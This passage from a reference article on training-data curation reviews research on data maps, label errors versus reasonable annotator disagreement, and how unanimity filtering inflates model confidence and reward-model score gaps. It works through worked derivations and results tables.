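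### Unstable predictions and human disagreement

Swayamdipta and colleagues also compared their map with annotator agreement on SNLI's development set, where each pair has several labels. Annotators usually agreed on pairs with high model confidence and often disagreed on pairs with low model confidence. Variability added little information about agreement beyond what confidence provided.

The success of the model-ambiguous third therefore doesn't show that examples on which people disagree help a model. The low-confidence third is more relevant, because it probably contains more human disagreement. Models trained on it beat those trained on the full dataset on all four out-of-distribution tests, though only by 0.2 to 0.3 points on NLI Diagnostics. But that third also contains hard problems with clear answers, and nobody counted how many of its examples people disagreed on.

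A direct test would be to train one model on examples that people disagree about and another on the same number of examples they agree on, then test both on independently collected data. Leonardelli and colleagues made such a comparison with offensive tweets, but their test tweets came from the same collection as the training tweets.

Low confidence can also mean that a label is wrong. To study this, Swayamdipta and colleagues switched the labels of 1% of the WinoGrande training examples. They chose examples from the easy region, where the original labels were probably right. After retraining, the switched examples had much lower confidence and somewhat higher variability. A simple detector that used only confidence perfectly separated switched examples from clean ones in a balanced test, while one that used only variability had an F1 of 0.70.

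The researchers then ran the confidence detector on the original labels. It flagged only 31 examples in WinoGrande but about 15,000 in SNLI, roughly 3% of that dataset. Two of the researchers relabeled a sample without seeing the original labels or the detector's output.

| Dataset | Flagged examples that were mislabeled or ambiguous | Unflagged examples that were mislabeled or ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
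| WinoGrande | 67% | 13% |
| SNLI | 76% | 4% |

The detector finds problem examples well, but these figures don't separate mistakes from ambiguous items. Removing the flagged examples from WinoGrande made little difference to the trained model, as expected given how few there were.

The model-ambiguous region contains errors too. In one WinoGrande example from this region, Kayla dated many more people at once than Betty because one of them was in an exclusive relationship, and the model must choose which one. The dataset's answer is "Kayla", but it should be "Betty".

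*Data filtering methods for training language models* (2026), which compares data maps with confident learning on Russian text, suggests trusting the flags that both methods agree on. The two methods use different signals, so a flag from both should be more reliable than a flag from only one. But people have not yet checked the flagged examples, and both methods could flag a correctly labeled example because its wording is unusual.

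A later study measured human disagreement more precisely. Steele (2026), in *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning*, used the pairs that Nie and colleagues had given to 100 annotators each. He measured disagreement by entropy:

entropy = −(sum over labels of share × log share).

Entropy is 0 when everyone chooses the same label and about 1.10 when the votes split evenly among three labels. Steele trained six models and tracked the penalty, −log p, on each pair's majority label. In all 25 combinations of model, dataset and training method, the average penalty was higher on pairs with more disagreement, with rank correlations from 0.06 to 0.43.

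The average penalty is almost interchangeable with a data map's confidence, so its correlation with human disagreement confirms that low confidence and disagreement are linked. The link is weak, though, since even the strongest correlation explains only about 18% of the variation in the penalty. The true link may be somewhat stronger, because all of these pairs had originally drawn a three-to-two vote, so there were few completely clear pairs to compare with the rest.

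### Filters that remove easy examples

Some dataset builders remove easy examples and keep the difficult ones, which is roughly the reverse of consensus filtering. A common method, AFLite, trains many simple classifiers on random parts of a dataset, removes the examples that most of them predict correctly, and repeats. In a WinoGrande experiment by Swayamdipta and colleagues, a model trained on the one third of the data that AFLite selected scored 86.6% out of distribution, slightly above a model trained on the full dataset.

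In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) examined which examples AFLite keeps. They applied it to the test portions of SNLI and MNLI, using 18 language models in turn to supply the features for the simple classifiers. Human agreement was consistently high on the examples removed in the first round. It was lower on those that remained, and fell further as the researchers used stronger models.

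AFLite therefore tends to keep the examples that a consensus filter would drop. If it does the same with training data, its good results suggest that a dataset with many disputed examples can still produce a robust model. But Phang and colleagues studied only test sets, and they couldn't tell whether the examples it kept were hard, ambiguous or mislabeled.

Their study also shows a problem with testing models on difficult examples. Most of the models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test, but none scored above 45% after AFLite filtered it with the strongest model. The ranking of models also became unstable.

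### Attempts to repeat the result

Model-ambiguous examples have not shown an advantage in every test. *Harnessing Dataset Cartography for Improved Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (İnce, Zeraati and colleagues, 2023) tested them on two datasets that measure whether a model can combine familiar parts in new ways. In CFQ, the model turns a question about films or people into a database query. In COGS, it turns a sentence such as "A frog hopped" into a logical formula.

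The answers are long sequences, so the researchers had no single label whose probability they could track. They tried three substitutes for confidence: two averages of the probabilities of the correct symbols, and a measure of overlap between the model's output and the correct answer. The table gives the range of accuracies across these measures.

| Training data | CFQ | COGS |
|---|---|---|
| All | 38.7% | 42.5% |
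| Random third | 34.0% | 18.7% |
| Hard-to-learn third | 34.7–36.6% | 45.4–53.5% |
| Model-ambiguous third | 17.7–23.5% | 3.3–26.7% |
| Easy-to-learn third | 9.9–12.4% | 0.0–0.1% |

On CFQ, training on the model-ambiguous third worked much worse than training on a random third. On COGS, the result depended heavily on how the researchers measured confidence. Training on the hard-to-learn third worked best on both datasets, and on COGS it beat training on the full set.

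Computer programs generated both datasets, so the hard examples are difficult problems with one right answer, not annotation errors or examples that annotators disagreed about. The results support keeping such problems, but they aren't evidence about human label variation. İnce and colleagues also trained their models from scratch, whereas RoBERTa-large had already learned from a large body of text, which may be another reason the results differ.

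Hard examples can harm a model when many labels are wrong. In *Evaluating and Crafting Datasets Effective for Deep Learning With Data Maps*, Bishnu, Gondoputro and Andrew (2022) repeated the SNLI experiment with a smaller model, DistilRoBERTa. They trained once on each subset and tested on SNLI's own test set.

| Training data | Accuracy on SNLI |
|---|---|
| All | 89.8% |
| Model-ambiguous third | 88.9% |
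| Random third | 87.9% |
| Easy-to-learn third | 82.9% |
| Hard-to-learn third | 58.6% |

The model-ambiguous third again beat a random third, but by only a point. The hard-to-learn third did far worse than in the original study, where RoBERTa-large reached 91.8% after training on the same kind of subset. Bishnu and colleagues found several plainly wrong labels among the hard examples and suspect that these were partly responsible. The smaller model may also have been less able to learn from them.

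In all three studies, training on only the easiest third gave worse results than training on a random third. But whether the model-ambiguous or the hard-to-learn third works better seems to depend on the dataset, the model and the number of wrong labels.

### Examples that break a shortcut

Difficult examples may help by stopping a model from relying on shortcuts. In MNLI, a second sentence that contains "not" is often labeled "contradicts", and one that repeats many words from the first is often labeled "follows". A model can do well on MNLI by learning these patterns and then fail on data where they don't hold.

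Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Learning from Others' Mistakes* with a very small model, TinyBERT. They looked at 1,000 training pairs that the model got wrong with confidence. In 43% of them, it had chosen "contradicts" when a sentence contained a negative word, and in another 43% it had chosen "follows" when the two sentences shared many words.

They then trained a larger model, BERT, adding TinyBERT's scores to BERT's during training. BERT had little to learn from pairs that TinyBERT already got confidently right, so training concentrated on the pairs where the shortcuts failed. The out-of-distribution test was HANS, a set of 30,000 pairs of sentences that share many words. The second sentence follows from the first in half of the pairs.

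| Training method for BERT | MNLI | HANS, sentence follows | HANS, sentence doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5% | 98.1% | 26.7% |
| Focused on TinyBERT's mistakes | 81.4% | 81.1% | 56.4% |

Average accuracy on HANS rose from about 62% to 69%, while accuracy on MNLI fell by three points. The new model was better at rejecting false matches and worse at accepting true ones, so part of the change was that it answered "follows" less often.

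An example can have an obvious answer even when a shortcut gives the wrong one. Careful human judges would usually agree on such an example, so a consensus filter based on their votes would keep it. Models that all rely on the shortcut might split on the same example or agree on the wrong label. The nine judges in Kohli's study, for instance, shared a tendency to choose "contradicts". Filtering by model votes could therefore remove the examples most useful for new kinds of data, even when people agree on them.

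### Building a dataset from ambiguous examples

In *WANLI*, Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) used a data map to create new examples. They took the most ambiguous quarter of MNLI, grouped each example with four similar ones that had the same label, and asked the language model GPT-3 to write new pairs that followed the same pattern.

Next, they kept the half of the new pairs on which a model trained on MNLI was least stable. These pairs had no labels, so the researchers computed the variability for each possible label, using copies of the model saved after each epoch, and took the highest value. Finally, two people reviewed each pair and labeled it, revised it or discarded it. The finished dataset has 107,885 pairs.

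The researchers trained RoBERTa-large on WANLI, on MNLI (about four times as large), and on the two combined. They evaluated it on eight tests that differ from both datasets.

| Test | MNLI | MNLI and WANLI | WANLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLI Diagnostics | 68.5% | 71.6% | 72.7% |
| HANS | 78.1% | 82.0% | 89.3% |
| QNLI | 52.7% | 68.4% | 81.4% |
| Winograd NLI | 56.1% | 60.1% | 67.3% |
| Natural Questions NLI | 62.3% | 63.2% | 64.2% |
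| Adversarial NLI | 32.4% | 36.8% | 41.1% |
| FEVER-NLI | 68.3% | 70.8% | 70.1% |
| BIG-Bench NLI | 64.7% | 70.8% | 85.2% |

Models trained on WANLI outscored those trained on MNLI on all eight tests, and adding MNLI to WANLI lowered the score on seven of them. The gains are large, but ambiguity may not be the cause, because the two datasets also differ in who wrote the pairs and how people checked them. The researchers couldn't measure what each step contributed because repeating the whole process without the ambiguous seeds would have been too expensive.

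WANLI also includes pairs that the two reviewers labeled differently. The researchers picked one of the two labels at random instead of discarding the pair. In one such pair, the first sentence says that violent crime has dropped by almost half, and the second says that it has not dropped by half. One reviewer chose "follows" and the other chose "contradicts", depending on how they read "almost half". Liu and colleagues judged that many of these disagreements reflected real ambiguity rather than carelessness.

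A dataset can therefore work well without a unanimity filter. But the researchers didn't train a model on WANLI without the disputed pairs, so those pairs could have helped, made no difference or slightly reduced the gains.

Builders can also ask language models directly for ambiguous examples. In *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026) showed language models examples from all three regions of a data map and told them to write ambiguous ones. The map was made with BERT, so the language models were imitating examples on which BERT's predictions had been unstable. Such a prompt may not produce examples that people disagree about.

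### Data maps in language-model fine-tuning

Recent studies use data maps to choose examples for fine-tuning chatbots and other large language models. Qin, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Cartographer*, track the probability of each reference answer, adjusted for its length. They rescale confidence and variability to run from 0 to 1 and score each example by

0.5 × confidence + 0.5 × variability − 0.2 × (distance from the median confidence and variability).

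The score always rises with confidence, so this method favors examples that the model can learn over those on which its confidence stays low. Human disagreement is more common among the low-confidence examples. Qin and colleagues used the method to select 10% of a legal dataset and 15% each of a medical and a financial dataset. The table gives average accuracies for two models.

| Model and subject | All data | Random selection | Selected by score |
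|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B, medicine | 53.1% | 48.6% | 51.5% |
| LLaMA-2-7B, law | 34.2% | 35.4% | 44.7% |
| LLaMA-2-7B, finance | 58.6% | 74.6% | 77.9% |
| Qwen2-7B, medicine | 64.9% | 63.0% | 63.6% |
| Qwen2-7B, law | 54.1% | 53.5% | 59.3% |
| Qwen2-7B, finance | 80.0% | 76.2% | 78.8% |

Overall, the selected examples beat a random selection. But most of the gain in law came from one of three tasks, classifying legal cases, and most of the tests resembled the training data. One medical test came from a source that wasn't in the training set, the MMLU benchmark. On that test, the selected examples beat random ones by 5.9 points with LLaMA-2 but trailed by 0.4 points with Qwen2. These results are good evidence that data maps can find useful training examples, but they show little about whether those examples help on new kinds of data.

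*Low-Confidence Gold* (2025) describes a method that selects instruction-tuning examples with low confidence scores, without using a data map. Enlarging the selection from 1,000 to 6,000 examples improved results on reasoning tasks such as school math problems. Loosening the threshold to include 9,000 examples made results much worse, which the paper attributes to noise. Difficult examples can thus help in fine-tuning, depending on the threshold.

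The training method also affects what a model learns from disputed examples. Many developers fine-tune with LoRA, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of added weights. In Steele's experiments with LoRA, the penalty on the most disputed pairs rose during training in all six models, even though those pairs were in the training set. When he instead updated all the weights of the four smaller models, the penalty on disputed pairs fell.

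Steele thinks the main reason is LoRA's limited capacity, which may not be enough to fit the clear and the disputed pairs at once. Wrong majority labels don't seem to be the cause, since the penalty rose by 0.18 when he trained one of the models on the full vote shares, compared with 0.17 when he used the majority label. A builder who keeps disputed examples and records the votes as soft labels may therefore still find that a model trained with LoRA learns little from them.

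## Whether errors can be told apart from reasonable disagreement

Defenders and critics of consensus filters could both accept a compromise that removes mistakes from a dataset but keeps reasonable disagreement. Weber-Genzel and colleagues argue for this and see no conflict between wanting clean data and accepting that an item can have several valid labels. A dataset builder who follows them deletes individual mistaken labels and keeps the item, whereas a consensus filter discards the whole item.

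The position is only useful if someone can tell a mistaken label from an unusual but valid one, which vote counts alone can't do.

### Judging reasons instead of counting votes

In the VariErr study, Weber-Genzel and colleagues tried to separate errors from reasonable disagreement by having four annotators explain their labels and then, in a second round, judge everyone's explanations, including their own. The annotators could choose more than one label for each of the 500 sentence pairs, and they produced 1,933 label-and-explanation pairs.

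A label is kept if at least one person who gave it still accepts the explanation they wrote for it. Otherwise, it counts as an error.

The annotators gave all three possible labels to the item about newspaper preprints, in which a price as low as 5 or 6 cents becomes "as much as $5".

| Label | Written by | Explanation, in short | Accepted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| follows | annotator 4 | $5 for a piece of newspaper | nobody |
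| neither | annotator 1 | the text only gives the low end of the price | all four |
| neither | annotator 3 | the text gives no maximum price | all four |
| contradicts | annotator 2 | the text says 5 or 6 cents, not $5 | annotators 3 and 4 |

"Follows" and "contradicts" are both errors because their authors rejected them, even though two colleagues found the reason for "contradicts" sensible. Only "neither" survives.

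The annotators gave 878 different labels across the 500 items, and 129 of these were errors by this rule. If the researchers had relied on the majority of the other annotators instead, 236 would have counted as errors. Relying on the annotator who gave a label keeps readings that only one person holds, but it also keeps mistakes that the annotator never notices.

### How well filters find the errors

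Weber-Genzel and colleagues then tested whether cheaper methods could find the same 129 errors. Each method ranked all 878 labels from most to least suspicious. The researchers scored each ranking by its average precision. At each true error, they calculated the share of labels up to that point that were errors, and then they averaged those shares. For example, a list with two errors, ranked first and fourth, scores the average of 1/1 and 2/4, or 75%.

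| Ranking method | Average precision | Errors in the first 100 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 14.7% | 14.7 |
| Data map, variability | 22.3% | 22.7 |
| Data map, confidence | 22.8% | 23.7 |
| GPT-4, scoring the explanations | 31.3% | 46 |
| Votes of 100 crowd workers | 32.5% | 35 |
| Votes of the four annotators | 40.8% | 42 |
| Other annotators' judgments of the explanations | 46.5% | 47 |
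| Four annotators' votes, with ties broken by data-map confidence | 50.4% | not reported |

The data-map scores, which track a model's probability for each label during training, did only moderately better than chance. They still improved the ranking by votes, because with four annotators many labels tie and the scores helped to order them. The scores had little or no correlation with human judgments, so they added information that the votes lacked.

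The success of simple vote counts supports consensus filters, but the definition of an error exaggerates that success. Annotators failed to confirm about 11% of their own explanations. If these failures were independent, a label given by one annotator would be an error about 11% of the time, and a label given by two only about 1% of the time, because both would have to withdraw their support. Popular labels are therefore unlikely to count as errors even when they are wrong. The method based on other annotators' judgments had the same advantage, because it added up approvals over all the explanations for a label. When the researchers averaged the approvals instead, its score fell from 46.5% to 42.2%.

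None of these methods is accurate enough to delete labels automatically. Removing the 100 labels that the other annotators trusted least would delete 47 errors and 53 valid labels, and leave 82 errors in the data. The valid labels flagged by mistake are also the ones that the middle position is meant to keep. Of the 100 labels that GPT-4 ranked as most likely to be errors, 54 were valid, and at least 43 of those came from items with more than one valid label.

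### What a change of mind proves

VariErr treats an annotator's second opinion as better than the first, which is doubtful when people are inconsistent. In *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026), the annotator who supplied the reference labels relabeled 232 images after three months and changed 54% of the exact labels. Most of the changes were small. Among images given a visibility rating both times, 94% stayed within one step on the scale. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert labeled the parts of three Sumerian myths three times, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. The expert had designed the categories, yet agreed with their own earlier labels at a kappa of only 0.17 to 0.29. This was a single reader on an unusually interpretive task, but it shows that a different second answer doesn't prove the first was a mistake.

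VariErr has some protection against this, because annotators reject a specific reason instead of just choosing another label. Even so, *From Ground Truth to Measurement* found that rejection depended heavily on the annotator and hardly at all on the item. In its statistical model of the VariErr data, a typical annotator rejects about 7% of their own labels. An annotator one standard deviation stricter rejects about 21%, and one who is one standard deviation more lenient rejects about 2%. These figures are rough because there were only four annotators, but they suggest that a different panel could have found far more or far fewer errors.

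The same analysis does lend some support to the middle position. The odds that a label differed from the consensus were about nine times as high on ambiguous items as on others, but the odds that annotators rejected their own labels were about a third lower. Annotators seem to stand by their readings of ambiguous items, as we would expect if those readings are valid. The evidence is partly circular, though, because the researchers used the annotations to decide which items were ambiguous.

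Reading other people's reasons can also change minds. In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (2018), Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues tested whether discussion could settle disagreements between crowd workers. Groups of three, each with one dissenter, discussed whether product reviews were sarcastic or whether a sentence said that someone had lived or died in a place. Afterwards each worker privately chose a label or voted "irresolvable". Groups were less likely to agree when members blamed the dispute on personal taste, a vague definition or contradictory evidence in the text. A careful second reading can't remove most of these causes, so disagreement that persists after discussion is a useful sign of real ambiguity.

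Agreement after a discussion is harder to interpret. Groups were less likely to agree when everyone wrote about the same amount than when one person wrote much more than another. Some of the agreement may therefore have come from persistence or deference rather than from someone noticing a mistake.

### Language models as judges of reasons

A second round would be affordable for large datasets if language models could write and judge the reasons. Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025) tried this in *EVADE*, using four models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families on the VariErr items. The models wrote explanations for each possible label and then scored how well each explanation supported its label.

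The first difficulty was that three of the four models generated reasons for all three labels on essentially every item, whereas people had given reasons for an average of 1.76 labels per item. The models also scored explanations highly when given them one at a time, and usually scored them lower when given the alternatives together. The best set-up, in which the larger Llama model received the explanations from all four models, reached an average precision of 26.8%, slightly better than a data map but worse than the 31.3% GPT-4 reached when judging explanations written by people.

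Zuo and colleagues also checked whether removing the suspected errors improves a trained model. They trained BERT, a small language model, on different versions of the labels, giving equal weight to every label an item still had. They compared its predictions with the votes of 100 people on 550 other sentence pairs. Better predictions have a higher F1 and a smaller distance from the vote shares.

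| Labels used for training | F1 | Distance from vote shares |
|---|---|---|
| All the annotators' labels | 0.584 | 0.170 |
| Annotators' labels, minus those they rejected | 0.550 | 0.251 |
| Annotators' labels, minus those Llama rejected | 0.610 | 0.192 |
| Every label Llama could argue for | 0.450 | 0.118 |
| Labels Llama still accepted after judging its own reasons | 0.621 | 0.072 |

Removing the labels that models rejected raised F1 in all 24 combinations of judging model, prompt and trained model, but moved the predictions further from the vote shares in 23 of them. Removing the errors that people had found in their own work made both F1 and the match to the vote shares worse.

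The fourth row shows a problem with the test, which weakens the apparent evidence against the middle position. Llama could generate an argument for every label, so that row amounts to training on an even three-way split for every item. It still brought BERT closer to the vote shares than the annotators' own labels did. The distance measure heavily penalizes a model for giving a low probability to an answer that some people chose, so deleting labels can worsen the score even when the labels are wrong. The vote shares also include the crowd's mistakes. The last row is more encouraging, because Llama's judgments improved on the even split by both measures.

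Newer models have done better on related tasks, but they still make more errors on valid alternatives. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), language models marking answers to riddles agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. The models wrongly rejected about 5% of the answers that people had labeled simply correct, but 25% to 29% of valid answers that differed from the expected one. They shared about two-thirds of their errors, so adding a second model would catch only some of them.

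*On the Limits of Scale* (2026) describes a more direct test. Three researchers and two language models reviewed questions that vision-language models had apparently got wrong, to decide whether the answer was wrong or the question had a bad or ambiguous label. The researchers blamed the label for 15.7% of the 127 questions they checked. The rates were lower for the language models, at 2.6% for GPT-5.4 and 10.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The human sample included extra questions that a model had flagged, which may account for part of the gap.

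GPT-5.4 agreed with the researchers' majority on 88.2% of the questions. Claude agreed on 84.3%, the same rate a judge would have reached by never finding the label at fault. The test also put bad labels and ambiguous questions in one category, so it doesn't show whether the models can tell them apart.

Models are more reliable at finding plain mistakes. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) used four language models with four prompts each to check whether one text is factually consistent with another. When the models together were more than 95% confident that a label was wrong, experts agreed with them over two-thirds of the time. Training worked better when the researchers reversed such labels than when they kept them or deleted the examples. But most of these questions probably have one right answer. Two experts agreed on 75.7% of the disputed examples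 at first and on 93.2% after discussing them, so there was little lasting disagreement for a filter to remove by mistake.

### Separating groups from careless answers

Most existing datasets don't include annotators' written reasons for their labels, but some record who the annotators were. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) uses this information to keep disagreements between groups while removing careless answers. It allows each group of annotators its own true label for every item, whereas older methods estimate one true label per item and treat anyone who differs from it as less reliable.

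The method assumes that an annotator either gives their group's label or answers without regard to the item. If θ is the chance that they answer properly, then

p(annotator gives label a) = θ × (1 if a is their group's label, otherwise 0) + (1 − θ) × ξ(a),

where ξ(a) is how often that annotator picks label a when answering carelessly. NUTMEG estimates θ and ξ for each annotator, along with the group labels, by looking for the values that best explain all the votes.

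Suppose three people from group A call a joke harmless and two from group B call it offensive. If each person answers carefully 90% of the time (θ = 0.9) and careless answers are split evenly between the two labels, each person gives their group's label 95% of the time. If "harmless" is the true label for both groups, the chance of these votes is 0.95³ × 0.05², or about 0.2%. If each group has its own label, the chance is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. The method therefore classifies the votes as disagreement between the groups.

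But if only one person from group B had voted, the method would still assign a 95% probability to their answer being the group's view. The only protection against a careless answer is that person's record on other items. Each item therefore needs many votes when a group is small. In simulations where the minority made up 10% of annotators, it took more than 15 votes per item to recover the minority's labels with 92% accuracy. Five were enough when the minority made up 30%.

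In another simulation, 150 annotators from a majority and a minority group labeled 500 items, with five votes per item. As the groups disagreed more often, majority voting and the other older methods increasingly missed the minority's labels, while NUTMEG recovered most of them. Its estimates of how careful each annotator was correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a similar method that assumes one true label. However, NUTMEG overestimated disagreement when the groups almost always agreed, meaning it counted some careless answers as a group's opinion.

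The simulated annotators followed NUTMEG's assumptions exactly, much as the artificial errors in the first tests of confident learning followed that method's assumptions. Using real data, Ivey and colleagues trained models to predict how people of different ages, races, genders and levels of education rate texts. Training on NUTMEG's labels gave politeness predictions closer to each group's votes than training on majority labels, MACE's labels or the raw votes, but there was no significant difference for offensiveness.

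The researchers think opinions on offensiveness didn't differ by these demographic groups. Some people object to any vulgar word, while others accept one in an encouraging message. NUTMEG treats disagreement within a group as carelessness, so it can discard a reasonable view if the groups don't match how opinions differ. VariErr avoids this problem because a person's reason can be valid whatever group they belong to.

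### The cost of a second round

Checking reasons takes a lot of work. The four VariErr annotators each spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second, for a total of 164 hours, or about 20 minutes per item. Schaekermann and colleagues' discussions took 18 minutes per item for a group of three, and cost at least $1.80 in pay. Jeon, Medler and colleagues used a safety filter that discarded about 256,000 replies. Two rounds of annotation on those replies would take about 84,000 hours at VariErr's pace, or a year's work for about 40 people.

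Nahum and colleagues estimate that language models annotate 100 to 1,000 times more cheaply than people, so a builder could use models to choose which items deserve human attention. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) supports this approach. In its more reliable datasets, the average agreement of 13 language models with a person fell from about 0.89 on clear texts to 0.66 on ambiguous ones, and the models also disagreed more with each other on texts that divided people. In *CulturalRiddles*, people disagreed on about 27% of the answers that divided two model judges, and on about 3% of the rest. The method would miss items on which the models make the same mistake, so a builder should also check a random sample of the items on which they agree.

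*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) uses disagreement between models to direct experts' work. In one experiment, experts labeled 120 selected remarks from conversations and wrote a reason for each label. A language model then used the reasons to revise the labeling guide. Each reason can therefore help to label later items as well, through the clearer guide.

Some safety datasets already use a second round of labeling without people. In *Disagreement-Guided Agentic Data Curation for Multimodal Safety* (2026), three models classify each generated image. If they disagree, each model receives the others' reasons and votes again. If they still disagree, three stronger models decide by majority vote. The pipeline keeps the disputed images and records the vote split. Dataset builders can then have people review the images on which the stronger models disagreed, or train on the vote shares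 instead of the winning label.

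## What consensus filtering does to calibration

A unanimity filter can make a model overconfident about disputed items even if every label it keeps is reasonable. Five reviewers who lean 60 to 40 on a question will sometimes all vote the same way, and the filter keeps the question only when they do. The training data then contains their unanimous answer without any sign that the question was disputed.

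### How 60% becomes 88%

The following derivation is this reference's own, not a published result. It starts from the chance that an item survives a unanimity filter with k independent voters, p^k + (1 − p)^k, where p is each voter's chance of picking "safe" over "unsafe". The first term is the chance that they all pick "safe", so among the items that survive, the share labeled "safe" is

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

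The odds of "safe" are its probability divided by the probability of "unsafe". They start at p / (1 − p), and filtering raises them to the power k. The logarithm of the odds, called the log-odds, is therefore multiplied by k:

log-odds after filtering = k × log(p / (1 − p)).

For the teacher's question about slurs, with p = 0.6 and five reviewers, filtering raises the odds from 1.5 to 1.5^5, or about 7.6, which is a probability of 88%. A model trained with the usual logarithmic penalty does best by matching the label shares in its data, so it learns to predict 88%. The table shows what it would learn under other rules.

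| Voters who favor the label | One vote | Majority of 5 | At least 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 68% | 79% | 88% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | 94% | 99% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 99% | 99.9% |

Even splits stay even. The distortion from five unanimous votes is greatest for majorities of about 65%, which become 96%.

The derivation assumes that the voters are independent, that the dataset has many items of the same kind, and that the model can recognize the kind and match its label shares exactly. Judges who share their mistakes break the first assumption. If five judges always vote alike on a random 40% of items, a 60% majority becomes only 63% after filtering. The labels are less distorted because requiring unanimity removes fewer items. The value of p also depends on who votes, so if language models nearly all agree on an item that divides people,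 a model trained on their labels will be overconfident under any threshold.

Whether consensus filtering harms calibration depends on why the voters split. Suppose an item has one right answer, and each voter independently finds it 60% of the time. After filtering, 88% of the surviving labels are right, so the model's confidence in the right answer moves closer to the truth. But if people split 60 to 40 for good reasons, the accurate forecast is 60%, and filtering moves the model away from it.

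The closest published theory is in *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022), which studies majority labels in logistic regression, a simple model in which the log-odds are a weighted sum of an item's features. When m people label each item, training on majority labels inflates the weights by a factor that grows roughly as √m, while training on every vote gives the correct weights. In the table above, a majority of five multiplies the log-odds of a 60% preference by about 1.9, compared with 5 for unanimity.

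Cheng and colleagues also found that majority labels have an advantage when the model gets the voting process wrong. In that case, collecting more votes per item stops improving the boundary between the two classes unless the builder merges the votes into majority labels. They therefore see practical value in cleaning data when nobody can model the uncertainty correctly. If the model describes the voting process correctly, training on every vote is the better way to find the boundary too. Their theory assumes that all voters share the same underlying boundary, so it covers people who waver on close cases better than groups with opposed views.

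### The effect on reward scores

In the standard design for reward models, called Bradley-Terry, the gap between two responses' scores determines the predicted chance that a person prefers the first response:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A)).

The score gap is the log-odds of the preference, and a unanimity filter multiplies it by k, the number of votes per comparison. If 60% of people prefer a response, the accurate gap is 0.41, but training only on comparisons where all five votes agree produces a gap of 2.03. The order of the two responses stays the same, so an accuracy test would not reveal the change.

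Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used these scores directly as the reward when they trained early chat assistants at Anthropic. Their reward models learned from one person's choice per pair (k = 1). For models trained only on helpfulness data, the gaps between scores matched people's actual preferences very well. Models also trained on harmlessness data were slightly underconfident. A reward model trained without a filter can therefore be well calibrated, at least on responses like those in its training data.

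The reward in that set-up also includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Multiplying the scores by five has the same effect on the best policy as cutting the penalty's weight to a fifth. Suppose only two responses are possible, the starting model gives them equally often, and the penalty has a weight of 1. The best policy gives the favored response 60% of the time under accurate scores and 88% of the time when those scores are multiplied by five.

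But Bai and colleagues gave the penalty a weight of only 0.001. With a penalty this weak, the best policy would nearly always give the higher-scoring response, whether or not a filter had widened the gap between scores. Some methods also rescale rewards during training, which would cancel a uniform increase in the gaps.

### Undoing the stretch after training

In the ideal case, a builder can undo the filter's effect by dividing all of the model's log-odds by k. With k = 5, log-odds of 2.03 become 0.41, which brings the prediction back to 60%. This is an example of temperature scaling, which divides a trained model's output scores by a single number, the temperature. Builders usually choose the temperature that works best on held-out data.

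The held-out data used to fit the temperature must include items that the filter would remove. Among the teacher's questions that survive five votes, 88% have the label "safe", so a model that assigns "safe" a probability of 88% looks perfectly calibrated on them. The best temperature for those questions alone would be 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) demonstrated a similar problem with majority labels in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*. They built an artificial dataset with two clear groups of items and one ambiguous group, in which 70% of votes went to one label and 30% to another. They measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and how often its answer matches the label. Temperature scaling on majority labels reduced the error against those labels from 3.25% to 1.11%, but raised the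 error against individual votes from 6.26% to 9.64%.

The researchers then used real votes on the small pictures in CIFAR-10H and the sentence pairs in ChaosNLI. They fitted the temperature to different versions of the held-out votes and measured calibration error against individual votes.

| Model and data | No rescaling | Majority labels | One random vote per item | All votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
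| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10H | 4.97% | 4.29% | 1.45% | 1.51% |
| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-10H | 4.99% | 4.48% | 0.81% | 0.85% |
| RoBERTa-large, ChaosNLI | 27.79% | 10.55% | 2.82% | 3.22% |
| DeBERTa-v3, ChaosNLI | 35.97% | 11.63% | 3.20% | 3.45% |

One vote per item worked as well as 50 or 100 for estimating the temperature, because it is a single number fitted to thousands of items. For ResNet-50, the temperature was 2.03 with majority labels and 3.18 with the full votes. A builder who filters the training data can therefore correct much of the overconfidence by setting aside some unfiltered items, which need only one vote each.

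More flexible correction methods did not help when Tao and colleagues fitted them to majority labels, because the problem was in the labels. One method, which chose a separate temperature for each item, did slightly worse than a single temperature on all four models in the table.

Rescaling can't replace the items that the filter removed. At p = 0.6, fewer than 9% of items survive five votes. Suppose a dataset has 20 kinds of such items, with ten of each. Each kind has a 40% chance of losing all ten, so about eight kinds would vanish from the training data. The model would have to extrapolate to them from other cases, and might be overconfident about some kinds and underconfident about others, which a single temperature can't correct.

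### Rescaling compared with retraining

Builders who still have the annotators' votes could retrain the model on them instead. In *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026) tested how much this adds to rescaling, using Instagram comments that five people had rated for the severity of bullying. All five agreed on only 4.1% of the 9,553 comments, so a unanimity filter would keep 392.

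The researchers measured the squared distance between a model's predicted shares for "mild", "moderate" and "severe" and the actual vote shares. A perfect model would still score about 0.069, because five votes are a noisy sample of what people think. The last column shows how much of the gap between the first row's score and 0.069 each method closes.

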